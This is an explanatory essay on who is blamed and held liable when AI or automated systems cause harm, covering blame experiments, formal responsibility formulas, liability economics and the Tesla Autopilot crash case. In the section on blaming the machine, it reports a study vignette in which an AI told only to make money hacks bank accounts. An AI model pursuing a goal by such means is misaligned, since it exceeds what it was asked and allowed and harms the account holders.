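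Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied whether people blame drivers less for crashes they could hardly have prevented. They recruited 250 people to read about a car that drives itself well for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

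Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but these judgments had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and gave daydreaming drivers and drivers looking for a podcast about the same rating. They rated the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points below the driver, and did not rate them higher when the driver was less able to act.

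Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because people's minds wander when they supervise a machine for long periods. Many participants answered that the driver had chosen to use a car that needs supervision. That is a fair reason to blame someone who opens a news article at the wheel, but a weaker reason to blame a daydreamer, and weaker still for an attentive driver who got no warning. The question also asked only how "responsible" each party was, so some participants may have meant that watching the road was the driver's job.

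### When people blame the machine or its maker

The pattern reverses when the car drives entirely by itself. When such a car failed to avoid a pedestrian, Awad and Levine's participants gave the car or its maker 76 points and the person inside 33. Unlike the driver in Beckers and colleagues' study, that person had no duty to supervise.

Who chose the harmful act also matters. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. The hacking was the same in every version, but the user's instructions differed:

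| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the method) | 49 | 73 |

Another experiment swapped the roles. An AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave that person 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. So they blamed the AI more than an innocent user, but less than a human who did the same thing. Studies disagree partly because some compare the AI with an innocent user and others compare it with a human who made the same choice.

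*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues (2021) in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

Carro and Lagnado also added to the story a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. Participants judged the developer harshly, and about equally in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Awad and Levine's participants rated only the human and one representative of the machine, so they could not divide the industry's share of the blame among several companies.

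### People who work alongside an AI

The loan studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describe a two-member team at a bank that makes a harmful mistake, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. One member is a person, and the other is either an AI or a second person. Nobody can tell which member caused the mistake.

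Across four studies with 1,801 participants, people held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. The researchers suggest that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

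The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* used a task instead of a story. Its 274 participants guided a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People without a real choice felt less connected to a crash, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. An employer who leaves a supervisor only one possible action may therefore end up with nobody who feels responsible for it.

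### Mock jurors and medical AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Following advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not offer similar protection.

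Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a different situation on about 1,300 US adults. A radiologist missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and the patient sued. These are the shares of mock jurors who sided with the patient:

| Missed condition | AI missed it too | No AI | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
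| Brain bleed | 50% | 56% | 73% |
| Cancer | 64% | 65% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case given to the mock jurors. An AI that disagreed with the radiologist made losing the case considerably more likely, while one that agreed gave little or no protection. This gives doctors a reason to act on alerts they believe to be false. Most alerts from Epic's old sepsis software were false, but a trial would be about the one true alert that the doctor ignored. Telling the mock jurors how often the AI made mistakes generally reduced support for the patient, so a defence lawyer would want a jury to hear that figure.

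### What happens to the machine's share

Jurors can't assign fault to an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame instead. They gave 199 Americans two cases each. In one, an AI deletes the data of a man who had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. After learning that the AI could not bear any fault, they divided it again among the other three.

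In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One of them gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, which left out the AI, the same person raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the AI's share of fault "leaked" to the victim or the user in 73% of the cases where the AI was assigned any. But they counted any share that did not go to the deployer as a leak, even when people scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which is how US courts usually handle a share that a party cannot pay. Twenty-seven percent moved more fault to the victim or user than proportional scaling would have. Some of those people may just have changed their minds. The experiment can't rule this out, because no comparison group divided the fault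 twice without the new instruction.

The researchers then told participants how their percentages would affect compensation. Under one rule, a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. But only 10 of 258 allocations crossed a threshold that mattered under the rule the participant had seen, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

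### Delegation and honesty

If people expect less blame for what a machine does, they may behave worse when they use one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set a goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit, roughly 15% were honest.

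A person who writes the instruction "report a six whenever I roll a one" has to spell out the lie, but a person who chooses "maximise profit" does not. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that onlookers also blame the second person less. Vague instructions may therefore make people feel less guilty about cheating and do less damage to their reputation. This is a reason to hold people responsible for the results they could foresee from an instruction, as well as for its wording.

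### Blame as information

Some social scientists dismiss blaming an AI as scapegoating, because it distracts from the people who built and used it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI cannot be responsible, but think that people's complaints about it contain useful evidence. They sort these complaints into three types:

| Type | Typical complaint | Likely problem | Response |
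|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Nobody has explained the system well enough | Make it more transparent |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over decisions that people should make | Restore human oversight |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The outcome crossed a moral line | Review the rules for its use as well as the technology |

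The main example is a lawsuit by families of deceased patients against UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. The company says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Complaints of diminished control would give an investigator reason to check how often the reviewers overruled the tool and what happened to them when they did, which could help settle the dispute.

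This approach suits harm without malfunction, because a complaint can be informative even when nothing has broken. But Killoran and Park argue for the approach without testing it, and nobody has shown that the type of complaint predicts the type of failure. The approach also depends on people knowing they have been harmed, and the patients whom Optum's software ranked too low did not know.

### Whether the findings cover normal operation

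None of these experiments compares the same harm with and without a malfunction. Awad and Levine varied which driver made a mistake, but they did not say whether the machine's mistakes came from a fault or from its design. Beckers and colleagues varied the driver's distraction, Nyilasy and colleagues varied the type of teammate, and Carro and Lagnado varied the user's instructions.

Several of the scenarios still resemble harm from normal operation. Beckers and colleagues' car reached the limit of its abilities and signaled for help, as partly automated cars are supposed to. The AI that was told to make money satisfied the literal request by hacking bank accounts. The vignette in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes a company's AI rejecting a woman for a job and mentions no fault in the system. A medical AI that misses a cancer may be performing well within its stated error rate.

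Researchers could easily run a direct test by describing a fatal crash to participants, then telling half of them that a brake sensor had failed and the other half that engineers had deliberately programmed a one-second delay. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people would blame the company more for the delay, because someone chose it. But they might blame it less if they take "it worked as designed" to mean that nobody did anything wrong.

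### From blame to desert

Participants in these studies read a few sentences that present the facts as settled, whereas real jurors hear conflicting evidence for days, see the victim's family and argue with each other. Awad and Levine point out that answers about hypothetical cases differ from real life mainly when people predict their own behaviour, and less when they judge others. This offers some reassurance about the driving studies, but not about Nyilasy and colleagues' study, in which participants had to imagine their own guilt.

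Online samples can also be unrepresentative. The median age in Beckers and colleagues' study was 25, and about four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Awad and Levine collected their first data in 2017, before driverless taxis were common in any city, and opinions may have changed since.

The outcomes of two real cases fit the experiments. Uber's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment while the company faced no charges, and a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash and the driver the rest. But the operator and the driver had both looked away from the road, so their carelessness could be a simpler explanation.

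Even a perfect survey would show only whom people blame. Deciding who deserves blame requires facts about what each party knew and could have done, and Beckers and colleagues found that people sometimes disregard those facts. People also respond to details that should not matter. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, a user innocently asked an AI to make money and received 50 points of blame. When the researchers described the same AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user received 28. The user did the same thing in both stories, so at least one of those figures does not match the blame the user deserved.

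## Formal models of shared responsibility and liability

Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the same innocent user either 50 or 28 points of blame, depending on how the story described the AI. Some computer scientists have tried to get more consistent answers by writing formulas for responsibility. Economists instead use formal models to work out how a rule about who pays would change what companies do.

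### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause of an outcome a responsibility score of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause would make the difference. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

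Suppose a developer skips a test, a deployer sets no limits on how people use the system, a user doesn't check its output, and someone gets hurt. If the harm needed all three lapses, each party could have prevented it alone, so each scores 1. If any one lapse was enough to cause the harm, each party could have prevented it only if the other two had also behaved better, so k is 2 and each scores 1/3.

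These scores add up to 3 in the first case, so they are not shares of a total, and a court could not use them directly to divide compensation. They would also be a poor basis for punishment, because a developer would score 1 if its lapse were the only one but 1/3 for the same lapse if two partners were also careless.

The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes, so two people who describe the same accident differently can get different scores from the same formula. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the analyst records only who threw, each scores 1/2. If the analyst also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1 and Billy scores 0.

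*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which this measure predicted people's judgments about group members better than two rival formulas did. The measure is therefore a decent description of how people assign responsibility, though not necessarily of how they should assign it.

### Adding belief and cost

Responsibility in this sense ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

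Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take into account what it would have cost to act differently. They compare what a person did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The increase in probability is calculated from the person's beliefs. N is a number larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The person's final score is the highest one that any alternative produces.

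Suppose a developer could have reduced the chance of an accident from 10% to 6% by spending $30,000, and a deployer could have reduced it from 10% to 7% by spending $10,000, but neither did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame score multiplies the reduction each could have made by (1 − cost/N), so a larger N gives cost less weight. With N at $100,000, the developer scores 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 and the deployer 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027. With N at $40,000, the developer scores 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010 and the deployer 0.03 × 0.75 = 0.0225. Which of them is more to blame therefore depends on N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

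Formal models of responsibility don't always use a person's actual beliefs. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, such a model would use the probabilities the doctor should have known. The same would apply to a deployer that ignored a developer's published error rates.

The formula counts only harm that an alternative would have made less likely. If the screening tool misses 500 of the 10,000 ill people and the best alternative would have missed 300, the tool raises each ill person's probability of being missed by 2 percentage points, not 5. The score also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is, in their sense, fully blameworthy for the one death, so a high score doesn't mean the person acted wrongly overall.

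Members of a group can each have a low score even when the group could have prevented the harm. If every fisherman in a bay expects the others to overfish, each can believe that his own restraint would hardly matter, so each has a low score. Together they could have saved the fish, so their collective score is close to 1. This is an example of the problem of many hands. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's score among its members.

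### Four liability rules compared

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) judges liability rules mainly by their total cost, which is spending on care plus the average harm that still occurs. Suppose the accident in the last example would cause $1 million of harm to people outside both companies. If both take care, its probability falls to 3%.

| Who takes care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
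|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | 6% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Deployer only | 7% | $70,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | 3% | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

The developer's precaution prevents $40,000 of expected harm whatever the deployer does, and the deployer's prevents $30,000 whatever the developer does. Both are worth their cost, so the best total is $70,000. Whether the companies reach it depends on the rule, if each of them knows these figures, decides separately and wants to keep its own costs down:

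- Under strict liability on the developer alone, the deployer never pays for harm, so it saves its $10,000. The developer then faces $100,000 in expected damages without care, or $30,000 for care plus $60,000 in damages. It takes care, and the total is $90,000.
- If the companies split all damages equally, the developer's precaution reduces its own expected bill by only $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost. The deployer's precaution saves it $15,000 for $10,000. Only the deployer takes care, and the total is $80,000.
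- Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. When the deployer is careful, a careless developer would face the whole $70,000 of expected harm, so it spends $30,000 on care. When the developer is careful, a careless deployer would face $60,000, so it spends $10,000. The total is $70,000, but nobody was careless, so victims bear the remaining $30,000 themselves.
- The last rule is strict liability on the developer, except that a careless deployer pays instead. The deployer spends $10,000 to avoid at least $60,000. The developer then pays $60,000 with care ($30,000 for the precaution and $30,000 in damages) or $70,000 without it, so it takes care too. The total is again $70,000, and victims get compensation.

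Under the second rule, no split of the damages would give both companies enough reason to take care. The developer would have to bear at least three-quarters of the damages for a $40,000 reduction in expected harm to be worth $30,000 to it, and the deployer would have to bear at least a third, which adds up to more than the whole. Shavell shows that this problem is general when injurers act separately and can vary their care gradually, because each must face the entire harm to take the right amount of care. Negligence achieves this because a company that is careless while the other is careful pays for all of the harm.

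The choice between the last two rules matters most for harm without malfunction. The remaining $30,000 is harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful, such as harm to patients whom the screening tool misses while meeting its specification. Under negligence, neither company pays those patients anything.

Compensating victims is expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, paying out $30,000 would add at least $30,000 in costs and bring the total to at least $100,000, which is no better than if nobody had taken care. The estimates are old and come from ordinary lawsuits, and negligence cases cost money too. But if victims already have good insurance, the fourth rule's advantage could disappear.

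### How much people use the product

The number of accidents depends both on how much care people take and on how often they do the risky thing at all, which economists call the activity level. Comparisons of how liability rules affect the activity level go back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which sets aside legal costs, attitudes to risk and fairness.

Suppose competition pushes the price of the AI system down to what the two companies spend, and running it costs nothing. Under negligence, the price is $40,000, and a hospital that values the system at $50,000 buys it. But the full cost, including expected harm to patients, is $70,000, so society loses $20,000 on the sale. Under the fourth rule, the price would be $70,000 and the hospital would not buy. So even an AI product that everyone has built and deployed carefully can be used in too many places.

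Under strict liability, people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid the risk. Shavell proves that no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to the right level of activity.

If the victims are also the customers and know how risky each product is, they will pay more for a safe one, so companies will take care even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a company can't charge more for being safer, so it needs the threat of liability. If they underestimate the risk, as people who trust a flattering chatbot might, then in Shavell's model, strict liability is needed to stop them from buying too much. Market pressure doesn't protect the patients in the example, because they don't choose the software.

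### When courts make mistakes

Under negligence, courts have to know how careful a company was and how careful it should have been. Suppose they recognise a careless developer only 40% of the time. A careless developer then expects to pay 40% of $70,000, or $28,000, which is less than the $30,000 it would spend on care. The standard also cannot cover anything that courts are unable to observe, which might include how a company chose its training data. Under strict liability, courts do not have to judge the developer's care, although under the fourth rule they still have to judge the deployer's.

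Courts can also make the opposite mistake and find a careful developer negligent, which leads to waste. If they do this one time in five, the developer faces $6,000 in expected damages. Extra paperwork that costs $4,000 and reduces the error rate to one in twenty would cut expected damages by $4,500, so the developer would pay for it even if it prevented no accidents.

Courts may also be unable to tell what caused a particular injury. Suppose a company's system causes 30 of 100 similar injuries and nobody knows which 30. A court that requires a probability above 50% that the system caused an injury will make the company pay for none of them. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, where the company pays 30% of each claim. This gives the company the same incentive as paying in full for the 30 injuries its system caused.

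Some victims never sue. If only one in ten does, damages would have to be ten times the harm to have the same effect on the company as if every victim sued. This seems especially relevant to AI systems that work as designed, because their victims may not know they were harmed, as with Optum's software.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Under the fourth rule, the precaution costs $30,000 and makes the developer 4 percentage points less likely to lose everything it owns, so a developer with less than $750,000 in assets would rather take the risk. Negligence works for somewhat poorer companies, because taking care removes the whole 7% risk of paying. Under that rule, the developer takes the precaution as long as it has at least about $430,000.

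Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and reports that it blamed high development costs. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also mentions "potential litigation related liabilities".

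According to Law360, the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. That price would not cover its debts, although insurance or other assets might add to the proceeds, and it is unclear what the families would recover if their claims succeeded. The case illustrates how compensation can fail. It is weaker evidence that companies become careless when they lack money, because the lawsuits concern how the service worked before the money ran out.

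Smaller companies may have the problem from the start. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that many AI legal services come from early-stage companies with limited funds, and that providers often also limit their liability in their terms of service.

Shavell discusses several remedies. A law can make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it has some control over, such as a contractor for its subcontractor. It can require a minimum amount of assets, though this also keeps out small companies whose products would do more good than harm. Or it can require liability insurance, which companies with few assets tend not to buy voluntarily, since much of the premium would cover losses they could never pay. Compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, insurance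 may make the company less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for developers of the most advanced AI, reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all types of AI harm seen so far.

### Contracts and AI supply chains

The analysis of the four rules assumed that the companies decide separately, but a developer and a deployer usually have a contract. Under strict liability on the developer alone, the deployer's precaution would save the developer $30,000 and cost the deployer $10,000. If the developer pays the deployer $20,000 to take the precaution, both are $10,000 better off and the total cost falls to $70,000. An equal split of liability can lead to the same result if the deployer pays part of the developer's costs.

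Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds something similar in a model where one AI provider supplies several competing companies. Moving part of the existing liability from those companies to the provider changes neither safety investment nor anyone's profits, because the provider charges higher fees to compensate. But in this version of the model, the provider and each company bargain over the company's safety work as well as the fee. The result would be much less likely to hold if the provider could not check that work.

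Real companies often can't check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single party in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Contracts also depend on liability, because companies that don't have to pay for injuries have little reason to bargain over preventing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that these contracts divide losses between the companies, but not between the companies and the person harmed.

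Recent models differ on whether safety rules for deployers can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it, with revenue shares agreed in advance. In an example with invented numbers and the paper's simplest formulas, each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, which the companies share equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds one unit and makes a profit of 3, and the product has a safety level of 2.

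Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 1.9. The developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, which stays in the market because it still makes a profit of 0.19. The developer's profit rises to 3.8, and safety falls from 2 to 1.9. But if the regulator requires 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 from the finished product, each company adds 1.1 and makes 3.19. Safety and both profits are higher than without regulation, because each company had been investing too little, since it received only half the revenue from its own work.

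In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and detailed bargaining. Timing probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so it can charge more for an AI model that saves its customers safety work. In the example above, the developer's share is already fixed when it invests, so it gains nothing by saving the specialist money.

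Tsoy's provider may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. To get these results, Tsoy assumes that companies are similar, enforcement is perfect and errors become rarer in a predictable way as companies collect more training data. These assumptions reasonably describe a customer-service chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice, but Tsoy excludes catastrophes. The main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers, so the level of safety that maximises it could still be too low for the people who get hurt.

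## How courts have divided fault

In Shavell's models, everyone knows what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Courts have to work this out from conflicting testimony, and a jury may then have to assign each party a percentage of the fault.

### Two tests for a defective design

US product law separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from its design. A company can defeat a manufacturing-defect claim by proving that the product worked as designed, but that proof doesn't defeat a design-defect claim, because the injured person is complaining about the design itself.

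Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This covers the intended use and any other use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.
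- Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

Neither test depends on whether the product met its maker's specification. In the screening example, the company specified a tool that misses 5% of ill people. A patient could argue that a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative because it would have found 300 more ill people a year. The company would reply that it would also have caused 19,800 more false alarms. If one follow-up examination in 2,000 caused a serious injury, those false alarms would lead to about ten serious injuries, and the patient would have a strong argument. If the follow-up were surgery that seriously injured one person in 50, they would lead to about 400, and the company's threshold would look sensible. A patient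 who could point to a rival tool with fewer misses and no more false alarms would have a much easier case.

The consumer-expectations test is harder to apply to this tool because it is unclear whether the ordinary consumer is the doctor or the patient. A doctor who has read the label expects some misses, but a patient who hears "all clear" may not.

Under Florida law, a manufacturer does not have to choose the safest possible design or prevent every accident involving its product. The jury must judge the design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. California also uses two tests, but its second is more favorable to injured people because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

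### The crash on Card Sound Road

The Florida court set out these tests in Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that could steer within a lane and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. It limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer itself.

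He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car did not brake or sound an alarm. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, too late to help McGee much because he was looking at the floor.

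McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, he would have taken 11 seconds to cover that distance. An alert driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard on a dry road would have needed roughly 320 feet to stop. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning system had a range of up to 525 feet. An alarm at that distance would have left McGee about three and a half seconds to look up and start braking, which would have been enough only if he responded to it.

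In the three months the driver had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often cleared these "strikeouts" by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

McGee's beliefs about the car were inconsistent. He knew it would not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for driving it safely, but he testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. Tesla had once released a video with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Nobody showed that McGee had seen it, although he had probably watched other videos about the car online.

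### Tesla's defence and the alternative designs

Before the trial, Tesla argued that its emergency braking and collision warning were designed only to prevent a crash with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to react to the side of a parked car, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. After the trial, Tesla (2025) said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not operate the brakes.

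If that is right, the braking system did not malfunction. But the explanation also describes the design that the injured people were objecting to, in which a car could detect an obstacle without warning its driver. (One of their experts, Mary Cummings, did think the car had malfunctioned, but she could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the braking or the braking had failed by itself.)

The plaintiffs proposed three changes to the design, and Tesla had an answer to each:

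| Alternative design | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which prevents drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and Cadillac already restricted its own system | Only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had geofencing, and that car was designed for hands-free driving |
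| Better monitoring of the driver | McGee could clear a strikeout by parking for a moment | Only four cars used cameras to watch the driver, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Braking or warnings for obstacles outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe | No car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash, and such a system would react to obstacles that posed no danger |

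Tesla's answer is strongest on braking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a car passes a million parked vehicles for every one it is about to hit, and it wrongly brakes for one in 10,000 of them. It would make 100 needless stops for each real emergency. If one in 20 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, the system causes five collisions for each crash it prevents. Those five might be minor and the prevented crash fatal, but a carmaker could reasonably have wanted to improve the system before selling it. An audible warning would carry less risk, although drivers who hear 100 false warnings may ignore the real one.

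The answer on geofencing is weaker. More than 70 models lacked it, so it was unusual, but the Florida rule concerns the state of technical knowledge, and the Cadillac shows that engineers knew how to do it. The National Transportation Safety Board also recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replies that its system followed lane markings instead of maps, so drivers could better judge whether conditions were suitable.

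The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. This would have monitored drivers without new hardware, using information the car already collected. It is the hardest proposal to dismiss as hindsight, because Tesla had a record of McGee's behaviour before the crash.

The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and a crash can have more than one such cause. They argued that Autopilot made McGee complacent. Both experts conceded that he could have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it, but the plaintiffs did not have to rule out the possibility that he would have crashed anyway. Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to consider their theory. She had to draw reasonable inferences in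 the plaintiffs' favour at that stage, so her order did not establish that the theory was true.

In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury set these percentages by judgement, without a formula. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in Autopilot, each would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, so the jury had to compare how badly each party behaved and how much each contributed.

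### Warnings

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. Tesla pointed to the manual and to the message that told drivers, each time they switched on automatic steering, to keep their hands on the wheel. It also argued that companies do not have to warn people about obvious dangers such as driving without looking.

Under Florida law, a claim that a warning was inadequate usually fails if the person never read the warning, because better wording would not have helped. The rule does not apply if the manufacturer's failure kept the person from reading it. The plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to access because Tesla provided it only on the car's touchscreen.

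Even a perfect warning to McGee would have protected Benavides Leon and Angulo only if he had obeyed it, and they had not bought the car or agreed to its terms. Courts therefore have good reason to treat a warning as an addition to a safe design, not a replacement for it, when bystanders are at risk.

### What a developer has to foresee

Both design tests cover only foreseeable uses or risks, and negligence also depends on what a careful company would have foreseen. This seems to favour developers of AI systems, who often can't predict a particular output. Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor (2025) judge foreseeability by the conditions in which people use a system, instead of by its specific errors. On this approach, it is enough for the developer of a medical chatbot to know that worried people will use it without a doctor and that some of its answers will be wrong, even if the developer can't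 predict which ones.

Abungu (2026) asks how generally a court should describe the risk. The answer can decide the case, as three descriptions of the Key Largo crash show:

- A driver will drop his phone near a particular junction while pressing the accelerator. Nobody could have foreseen this.
- Drivers will sometimes be careless. Everybody could have foreseen this, but it is true of every car ever sold.
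- Drivers will use automatic steering on roads for which it was not intended, and some will stop watching the road because the car is steering. Tesla could have foreseen this from its own records of strikeouts and from the 2017 safety recommendations.

The third description is the most useful because it points to something the company could change. It also matches the standard many philosophers apply when tracing blame to an earlier decision.

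Evidence from after a crash needs to be weighed more carefully. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car, and that its name could lead people to trust it too much. Tesla points out that the regulator reached this conclusion five years after the crash. The finding supports the claim that the design was risky, but it can't show what Tesla knew in 2019.

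Developers have a serious counterargument. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that nearly any safety feature may embolden some reckless users. If a company is liable whenever that happens, the company might be safer selling a car with no driver assistance at all. The Chamber also warns about hindsight in industries that change quickly. The three-point seat belt was invented in 1959 and compulsory in new American cars by 1968, so a juror in 1968 might have thought a 1960 car was defective for lacking one.

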